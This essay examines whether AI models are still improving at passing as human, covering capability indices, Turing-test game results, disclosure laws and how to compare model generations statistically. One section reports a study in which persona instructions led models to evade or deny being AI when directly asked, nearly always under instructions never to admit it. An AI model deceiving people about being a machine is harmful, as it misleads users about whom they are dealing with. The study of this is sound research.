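Even if public releases stop getting better at passing as human, the underlying models may still be improving, though this argument does not show that they are.

### Capability has risen

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5 scores 150.

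| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Astra's score comes from Epoch AI's separate page on the model, because the other figures use data from 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an earlier edition of the index.

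The index has clearly risen, but much of the rise may have little to do with imitating people. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models without such reasoning, Epoch AI found a rise of only 6 points a year up to GPT-4.5, the last model in that series. Developers teach a model to reason after pretraining, largely by rewarding correct answers. This training could raise the index year after year without bringing the model's predictions any closer to what people write.

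Live conversation also leaves little time for reasoning. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the index, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version, scores 143.6. The difference is about a year's progress at the recent rate. So models' ability in quick chats may have grown more slowly than the top scores have.

### Whether capability carries over to imitation

The second premise is the weakest. Zhang and colleagues found little relation between imitation and standard performance measures, though only for image captions. Jones and Bergen's games provide a rough check for conversation. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B used the same persona prompt. GPT-5 scores 21 points higher on the index, but its win rate was only 3 percentage points higher, at 59 per cent against 56.

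Both rates are above 50 per cent, though, and above that level a higher rate no longer means closer imitation. The rates were below 50 per cent in the five-minute games without a persona, where GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and Llama 38 per cent. GPT-4.5 scores almost 9 points higher on the index, so its extra capability did not help it pass as human, at least under those instructions.

Results from fine-tuned models give the premise more support. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (index score about 116), GPT-4o mini (127) and GPT-4o (129) on human tweets, and the models with higher scores were then harder to detect. But three models are very few, and the index can't reliably separate GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini.

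The evidence therefore favours a narrower premise, that a more capable model could imitate people better if someone trained it to. Prompting alone may not be enough. Peng and colleagues prompted models to predict individual people's answers and got the best predictions from GPT-4.1, even though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score more than 12 points higher on the index.

### What companies train for

At a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints about GPT-5.2's writing by saying, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 had. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* adds that he described the decline as a trade-off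 in resources rather than a permanent direction.

GPT-5.2 scores almost 16 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index, so general capability rose while, by Altman's account, writing got worse. This is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities but weaker evidence about imitation, since many people also write unwieldy prose. Altman was also explaining a disappointing product, and it is more comfortable for a company to say that it was focused on other things than that it could do no better. His remarks also don't settle whether GPT-5.2 could still write well but its later training hid the ability, or whether it never acquired the ability.

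The announcement of GPT-6 Astra reflects similar priorities. OpenAI describes a model that fills in forms, updates customer records, organises calendars, analyses scientific data and tests software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. A customer who wants a form filled in gains nothing from an assistant that imitates human boredom or spelling mistakes. OpenAI may therefore have no reason to train its models to imitate people, and need not be hiding an ability to do so.

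That explanation doesn't work for companies that sell companionship. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has reported 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume, according to Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) in *Disclosure By Design*. They argue that companionship and role-play create powerful market incentives to simulate a person. If the underlying models are getting better at imitation, some of the gain should appear in these products, unless their makers use old or small models to save money. A lack of improvement in companion apps would therefore be stronger evidence that imitation has stalled than a lack of improvement in office assistants. The main studies of successive generations covered general-purpose models, so they don't show whether companion apps have improved.

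### Models that outsiders cannot test

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do more than its public release shows is to test the base model or retrain the assistant on ordinary human writing. Both usually require the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, so outside researchers depend on the access and fine-tuning service the company offers.

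Companies also withdraw models before researchers have finished studying them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already marks that model as deprecated and recommends a newer release, GPT-6.2 Astra. A researcher who wants to repeat last year's test with a better prompt may no longer have access to the same model.

A company may also restrict a model it considers dangerous. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it initially limited the model to businesses to give them time to fix vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Neither restriction is evidence that the model is unusually good at passing as human.

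The closest precedent is GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019, partly because it feared that people would use the model to impersonate others online. OpenAI released it that November. As far as is publicly known, no developer has held back a recent text model because it imitated people too well. Companies don't have to explain what they leave unreleased, but their silence isn't evidence that they have a model that imitates people perfectly.

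### Rules on telling people they face a machine

Companies now also have a legal reason not to build products that pass as human. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule applies whatever the system's level of risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

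The date caused some confusion because the EU changed other parts of the Act's timetable in amendments known as the Omnibus. Most of the rules for high-risk AI moved to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, moved to August 2028. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the amendments left Article 50 largely unchanged.

The main exception applies to a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the trade publication Net Influencer. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has no such grace period. The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July and has endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply. ComplianceHub puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3 per cent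 of turnover.

A clear notice in the chat window may be enough to inform users as Article 50 requires, and the model could still write exactly like a person. The marking duty could affect measurements of imitation more directly. One way to mark text is to bias the model's choice of words in a pattern that software can recognise but readers can't. A detector built to find that pattern would catch more of the company's text, even if the model had become better at imitation.

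China's rules are aimed at a narrower group of products. They cover services that simulate the "personality traits, thinking patterns, and communication styles of natural persons" while offering emotional care, companionship or support, in the translation that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, uses. The rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They limit how the models behave and make providers liable for breaches. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks the authorities want to reduce.

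The Chinese rules apply to companies with a commercial reason to make a model seem like a person. These rules could slow visible progress in companion apps or encourage providers to make their products more obviously artificial.

Neither law can explain much of the existing evidence, because most of the studies that found little or no progress tested models released before either law took effect. Companies may have prepared early, and California has had a law on bot disclosure since 2019, but a flat result for models from 2023 to 2025 needs some other explanation. The new rules will matter more for products released from now on.

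### How often models admit to being AI

Some developers themselves impose a similar rule on their models. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how reliably models do this. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. GPT-4o sorted the replies into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human. The researchers checked a sample of its decisions against human labels and found high agreement.

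As plain helpful assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, although Hume's EVI model did so much less often. A simple role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, reduced the disclosure rate to under half for most of the models. Instructions to stay in character whatever happened reduced it further. With instructions never to say that it was an AI, every model had a rate below 1.5 per cent.

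The researchers also added a sentence requiring the model to disclose that it was an AI when asked. The rate stayed below 25 per cent when the instructions to conceal this were still in place.

Evasive replies, such as "That's kinda deep for me", counted as failures to disclose, so a disclosure rate under half does not mean that all the other replies were claims to be human. The tests used only single questions in English, and the text models did not include the leading releases of 2026. In spoken tests of two of the models, GPT-4o's disclosure rate was higher than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

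A model's win rate can fall considerably if it habitually discloses that it is an AI. Judges asked outright whether a witness was human in 19 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. If GPT-4.5 with its persona had said it was an AI in all of those games and therefore lost them, its win rate would have fallen from 73 to about 59 per cent, assuming it had originally won as often in those games as in the rest.

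But a persona prompt can easily remove the habit, so the habit explains little about models that have been given one. If judges still recognise such a model, the cause is more likely to be how it writes or what it fails to understand. A model can also firmly claim to be human and still imitate one very badly.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to make disclosure much harder to switch off. Under their proposal, a model could play a role for as long as the user liked but would have to answer truthfully when asked whether it was human. It could say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about its role, but not to "Are you a human?" They rejected a fixed safe phrase that would always make the model admit it was an AI, because many users would not know the phrase and attackers would know what to train a model to ignore.

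Developers could build in this behaviour by rewarding honest answers, training the model on attempts to suppress them, or giving it written principles for criticising its own replies. They could also add a filter that intercepts evasive answers before the user sees them. The public product could then disclose that it is an AI every time, even though the model itself had not changed.

### What would count against hidden ability

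If a new release imitates people better, those who believe models are improving can call that progress, and if it doesn't, they can say that its training concealed the progress. If they argue this way, no evidence could count against their belief.

If assistant training can hide most of a model's improvement, a flat public record is only weak evidence that the underlying models have stopped improving. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a flat record is 95 per cent if they have stopped and 80 per cent if they are still improving but assistant training hides most of the gain. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability of a halt at 54 per cent. The record has still moved her slightly towards a halt, so she can't count it as evidence of hidden ability.

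Now suppose that researchers fine-tune each generation on human writing and still find no improvement. If that result has a 90 per cent chance if progress has halted and a 20 per cent chance if it has not, the probability of a halt rises to 84 per cent. Fine-tuning removes much of the assistant style, so it would be much harder to argue that the style was hiding an improvement.

Successive open base models would provide another check, since they have had no assistant training. If their text stopped getting closer to human text while their index scores kept rising, that would count against the second premise. It would also count against hidden ability if better prompts and more training examples helped old and new models equally and left both at the same distance from people. Either result would count only if the scores were well below the test's ceiling.

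Open models are now good enough for such experiments. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July, scores 157.3, more than 7 points above GPT-5. Outsiders can fine-tune an assistant as they choose once its weights are published, even if its base model is not.

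If the best open models stopped improving even after such training, the closed models might still be different. Researchers could test this on open models about four months later, when those models would reach the closed models' index score if the present lag held.

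## How to compare imitation across model generations

Better access to models would not be enough to show whether imitation is improving, because researchers would still have to compare new results with old ones, which can easily go wrong. In Jones and Bergen's live games, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent with a persona prompt, and GPT-5 later won 59 per cent with the same prompt. These results do not by themselves show that progress had stopped or that the newer model was worse.

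### From 73 per cent to 59

If the claim is about fidelity, the figures point the other way. GPT-5's score was 9 points from 50 per cent, while GPT-4.5's was 23 points away. The fall can only count as a loss of persuasiveness, and the model was not the only thing that changed between the two experiments:

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of game | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes, with no early finish |
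| Typical chat | 8 messages | 22 messages |
| Players | Students and Prolific participants | Prolific participants only |
| Games with the persona | 254 | 150 |
| Persona prompt | Chosen in trials where GPT-4.5 and Llama did best | The same prompt, chosen before GPT-5 came out |

Nobody searched for a prompt suited to GPT-5. Jones and Bergen also accessed the model as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which refers to whichever version is current rather than a fixed, dated one, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the test on the same model.

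Llama's win rate fell by 9 points among Prolific participants, so it does not offer a fixed point of reference. Its overall win rate was 56 per cent both times, but only the first figure includes students.

A fairer comparison uses each model's lead over Llama on Prolific. GPT-4.5 led by 10.8 points in the short games, and GPT-5 led by 3.7 in the long ones. GPT-5's lead was about 7 points smaller, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 22 points smaller to 8 points larger, so the games don't show whether GPT-5 was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Even this comparison assumes that ten more minutes would have lowered GPT-4.5's score by as many points as they lowered Llama's, and GPT-4.5 never played a long game.

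### How many games a comparison needs

GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games, or 72.8 per cent. The standard error of a win rate *p* over *n* games is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.728 × 0.272/254) = 0.028

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5.5 points either side. GPT-5 played fewer games, so its interval is nearly 8 points either side.

Comparing two models takes far more games than measuring one, because both win rates are uncertain. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if two win rates, *p* and *q*, really differ by *d*. The number of games they need for each model is

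n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/d²

When the rates are near 50 per cent, the terms in square brackets add up to about 0.5. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes about 1,570 games per model, while 10 points takes about 390 and 2 points about 9,800. At 15 minutes and two people a game, 1,570 games would take nearly 800 hours of participants' time for each model. With 150 games per model, roughly the number GPT-5 and Llama each played in the long games, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

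These numbers apply only if every verdict is independent. If each judge gives *m* verdicts on the same model, and any two of those verdicts have a correlation of *r*, researchers need 1 + (m − 1)r times as many games. With four verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.1, 1,570 games would become about 2,040. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem in the short games by having each judge face GPT-4.5 with its persona at most once.

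Linking two experiments through a shared model, as in the comparison with Llama, takes even more games. It involves four uncertain win rates instead of two, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 3,140 games for each rate, or about 12,600 in total. Testing the old and new models in the same experiment takes about 3,140 in total.

### When researchers find no difference

A small study will usually miss a small difference even when one exists. GPT-5 and Llama did not differ significantly in the long games, but the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5's advantage runs from −7 to 15 points. That is compatible with a modest decline, no change or considerable progress.

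Claims that a machine has passed face the same difficulty. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires them to confirm a null result. ELIZA is only a coarse check on the judges, because its win rate in the long games was 33 points below chance. Judges who can spot a program that crude may still miss a much smaller difference between a machine and a person.

*Can Humans Tell?* reports no significant difference between readers' ratings of human and machine news text (p = 0.38) and concludes that the readers could not detect the machine text. The p-value alone does not justify that conclusion, but the small size of the difference, 0.04 standard deviations, is better evidence. If the judgements were independent and divided about equally between human and machine text, the 95 per cent interval would exclude differences above about 0.12 standard deviations. However, the published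 counts can't all be right. The paper reports 2,318 judgements, but 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items would have made over 5,000.

The same study found that readers rated text from models with as few as seven billion parameters no differently from GPT-4o's. The test may have been at its ceiling, so this result doesn't show that the small models write as much like humans as GPT-4o does.

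To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, such as 5 points, and test two hypotheses, that the new model is at least 5 points worse and that it is at least 5 points better. If they can reject both, they conclude that the difference is smaller than 5 points. In practice, they check whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference falls between −5 and 5.

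Suppose two models win 51 and 50 per cent of their games, and researchers count them as equivalent if the 90 per cent interval for the difference stays within 5 points either way. With 1,700 games each, the interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, which establishes equivalence. With 150 games each, it runs from about −8 to 10, which is too wide to show either equivalence or a difference. If two models really are equal near 50 per cent, researchers need about 1,710 games per model for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence. If the true difference is 2 points, they need about 3,400.

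### Judges who learn, and judges who don't keep up

Even a very large experiment can mislead if the judges change between model generations. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) showed that judges can improve quickly. The researchers had GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many kinds and paired about 100 words of each continuation with a passage of similar length from the original. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, saw 17 pairs each. Those randomly assigned to receive feedback after every pair became significantly more accurate. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident.

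The public gets much less systematic feedback than this, but it has had years of practice with chatbots. Trott reports in *Language models and language change* that players of Jones and Bergen's 2023 public game did better if they knew more about language models and had played more rounds. The later three-party games showed no reliable benefit from such knowledge, so practice may not always prepare people to recognize a chatbot with a convincing persona.

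The signs people learn to look for in machine text can also go out of date. *Beyond pass or fail* describes two series of experiments, one with GPT-4 and one with GPT-5, in which 3,824 people each compared a human and a machine answer to a question about a short story, such as why a character had lied. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than people's. Judges still treated length as a sign of a machine in the GPT-5 experiments, although GPT-5's answers were not usually longer. When asked to identify the machine's answer, people who often used chatbots relied more on dense punctuation and a lack of typos, which did distinguish GPT-5 from people.

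A new model may have a temporary advantage that shrinks as judges get used to it. Researchers who test every model in the month of its release would measure that advantage along with any real improvement.

The wording of the question also affected judges' accuracy. Each judge saw two answers, one from a human and one from a machine, so asking which was the machine's was logically the same as asking which was the human's. Judges asked to find the machine's answer were right about 75 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 65 per cent with GPT-5. Judges asked to find the human's answer were right about 71 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 55 per cent with GPT-5. These percentages are rough conversions from the paper's measure of sensitivity.

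The decline in accuracy can't be attributed to the models alone, because the GPT-5 series also used new judges and new human answers. The researchers could have separated some of these effects by showing the old GPT-4 pairs to the new judges. They also trained a simple classifier separately on each series, using 12 features of the text, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. This is stronger evidence that GPT-5's answers were closer to people's, because a classifier retrained for each series doesn't rely on outdated cues.

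Software judges change as well, so a trend in their verdicts means little unless the same software judges every generation. In the same experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged their own answers, and GPT-5 was far more accurate. People were finding machine text harder to recognise, but those scores alone would suggest it had become easier. Hager and colleagues also found that newer models are generally better judges than older ones, with clear exceptions.

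Judges who grow more suspicious over time can seem to be getting better at spotting AI. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, followed a Reddit community whose members decide together whether pictures and videos are real. On 285 posts with known answers, the community was right 72 per cent of the time. Over about a year, the odds that it would call a genuine item AI-generated rose by about 16 per cent a month. It also seemed to catch more of the AI items, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly. Members had chosen these images and videos as challenges, so the rate may not apply to text. Growing suspicion could also lower a machine's score in two-party chats, though three-party tests largely avoid the problem.

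### When people start to write like models

People's replies may also change over time. Suppose people used to answer "Fine, thanks" 50 per cent of the time and "It was lovely!" 20 per cent of the time, but now give those replies 40 and 30 per cent of the time. If a model keeps giving them 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the total variation distance between its replies and people's falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and an ideal judge's accuracy on a single reply drops from 65 to 60 per cent.

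Some evidence suggests such a shift in vocabulary. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's continuations of texts with the human originals and listed the words the model overused. Those words have since become more common in published news, while matched comparison words have not. The increase was smaller than other researchers had found in scientific English.

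The shift can also reverse. In scientific papers, "delve" was very rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). The study attributes the fall to changes in the models and to people learning to recognise the word as a sign of AI. It found slightly more than a thousand affected words and treats this as negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in its collection. That comparison probably understates the change, because most of those words hardly ever occur.

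AI-associated words can become more common in print without any change in people's own language, since some authors paste in or lightly edit a chatbot's text. Speech is more informative, because people can't paste text into a conversation. Trott cites a study that found similar trends in podcasts and academic talks on YouTube, though some speakers may have been reading from scripts. The randomised trials in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) showed that help from language models makes people's writing more alike, but not that it changes what they write unaided.

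Detectors may already be registering the change. In a study of academic writing, *Style as a Confound* (2026), a detector called RoBERTa wrongly flagged as AI-written 92.7 per cent of older human texts and 96.4 per cent of those collected after language models became widespread. RoBERTa flags too many human texts to be useful for catching machines, but another detector also gave the later texts higher AI scores. However, some of the later authors may have had unacknowledged help from language models.

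Researchers can deal with both possibilities by comparing every model with two sets of human writing: samples from before ChatGPT, like those Nieth and colleagues used, and new samples written under observation without a chatbot. If a new model is closer than its predecessor to both sets, a change in human writing can't be the whole explanation.

### Old and new models in one experiment

The simplest way to keep judges and human writing constant is to test all the models together and randomly assign judges to them. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) tested nine models this way, but they were deliberately chosen from a single period, and all but one were released between December 2025 and early March 2026. That works for ranking competing models, but measuring a trend requires models released years apart, preferably from at least three generations.

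The main obstacle to comparing generations is that researchers can no longer run retired closed models such as GPT-4.5. They can still run older models with published weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and could include that model in every future test as a reference. For closed models, they can save a large collection of texts and chats while the models are available and show them to new judges later, although saved chats are a weaker test than live ones.

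Each model also needs the same amount of prompt tuning. Suppose the win rates of reasonable persona prompts vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, and pilot games identify the best one perfectly. The best of five prompts would then score about 9 points above average, and the best of 20 about 15 points above. A team that tried 20 prompts on the new model and five on the old one would report nearly 6 points of progress even if the models were identical. A fair experiment would use the same number of candidate prompts and pilot games for each model, then test each model's best prompt in new games with new judges.

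For each generation, researchers would ideally test four versions:

- the released assistant with its ordinary settings
- the same assistant with its best persona prompt
- the base model
- a version fine-tuned on human writing, with the same examples for every generation

With closed models, outsiders can usually test only the first two, and the fourth if the company offers fine-tuning. Varying the number of examples would help show whether more training brings further gains.

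Human judges should include both members of the public and people who have practised with feedback. The practice needs to cover every generation equally, or judges might be better prepared for some models than for others. Software judges should include one detector that stays the same and another that researchers retrain on each model's output, so that a new model doesn't pass more often just because the detector hasn't seen its writing before.

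Models should imitate a range of targets, from any convincing stranger to people the judges know, because judges can spot an imitation of someone they know in chats too short to expose an imitation of a stranger. Some games should also give the persona prompt to a human witness, to measure how much of a machine's win rate comes from the persona.

The whole plan is too large to carry out with human judges alone. Three generations, four versions and three chat lengths make 36 combinations. At 1,570 games each, that is more than 56,000 games, not counting any that involve acquaintances. Researchers could use software to judge every combination and reserve people for the most informative comparisons, such as those between the oldest and newest models with their best prompts and after fine-tuning.

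### How long judges need

Researchers can get more information from each game by recording how the judge's accuracy changes with the amount of text seen. They can then report how many words or minutes judges need to reach a given accuracy, such as 75 per cent. Barnett and Besiroglu's k-performance is a similar measure. A win rate can't show improvement in fidelity beyond 50 per cent, but the length judges need can keep growing, from a few minutes to an hour to a month of correspondence.

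Jones and Bergen's games give a crude example. Prolific participants playing against ELIZA correctly picked the human 73 per cent of the time in games of up to five minutes and 83 per cent in 15-minute games. Assuming a smooth curve between those points, they would reach 75 per cent after about six minutes. Against Llama and GPT-5 they had not reached 75 per cent after 15 minutes, so we know only that the time for those models is more than 15 minutes. The longest chat still limits what a study can measure, but researchers can extend the chats if participants have not reached 75 per cent by the end.

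To measure the length, researchers could show judges a human and a machine transcript side by side and ask for a verdict after 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and so on. Fixed stopping points are better than letting judges stop when they feel sure, because Milička and colleagues' participants were often confidently wrong. Early verdicts might influence later ones, so a separate group of judges should assess each length.

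This measure fails when judges prefer the machine, for example because it uses a slangy persona. They may never reach 75 per cent accuracy, even though the machine and the real person are easy to tell apart. Researchers should therefore also report the length at which judges become reliably wrong, and the lengths that practised judges and retrained software need. Accuracy might also level off at, say, 65 per cent, because people run out of clues they know how to use. A lower threshold would then still allow a comparison, if researchers chose it in advance.

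### What each pattern of results would mean

Judges may fail to identify a machine because its text contains no telltale signs or because they miss the signs. *Beyond pass or fail* calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Comparing human judges with well-trained detection software helps separate the two. Comparing versions of the same model helps separate the effects of assistant training from the limits of the underlying model.

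| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All generations score near 50% in short chats, but judges need longer to recognise newer models or do worse against them when they know the target | The short test is at its ceiling |
| People do no better than chance at any length, but retrained software finds each new generation harder to identify | The test with human judges is at its ceiling |
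| Released assistants are equally easy to recognise, but newer models imitate people better with their best prompts or after fine-tuning | A limit of released assistants |
| Equivalence tests find no improvement in any version, including base and fine-tuned models, and every test still has room to register it | A real plateau |
| The same saved texts from an old model get different verdicts than before | The judges have changed |
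| New models are closer to recent human writing but no closer to writing from before ChatGPT | Human writing has changed |
| Differences are not significant, but the intervals are wide | The experiment was too small to tell |

Even if two generations proved equal in every version, that would be weak evidence of a lasting halt, since progress may simply be uneven.

The equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as no improvement, should depend on how fast models improved before. If each earlier generation doubled the length of text judges needed to tell model from human, an experiment that ruled out any increase above 20 per cent would be good evidence that improvement had stopped, but one that could rule out only a tripling or more would be compatible with progress at the old rate.
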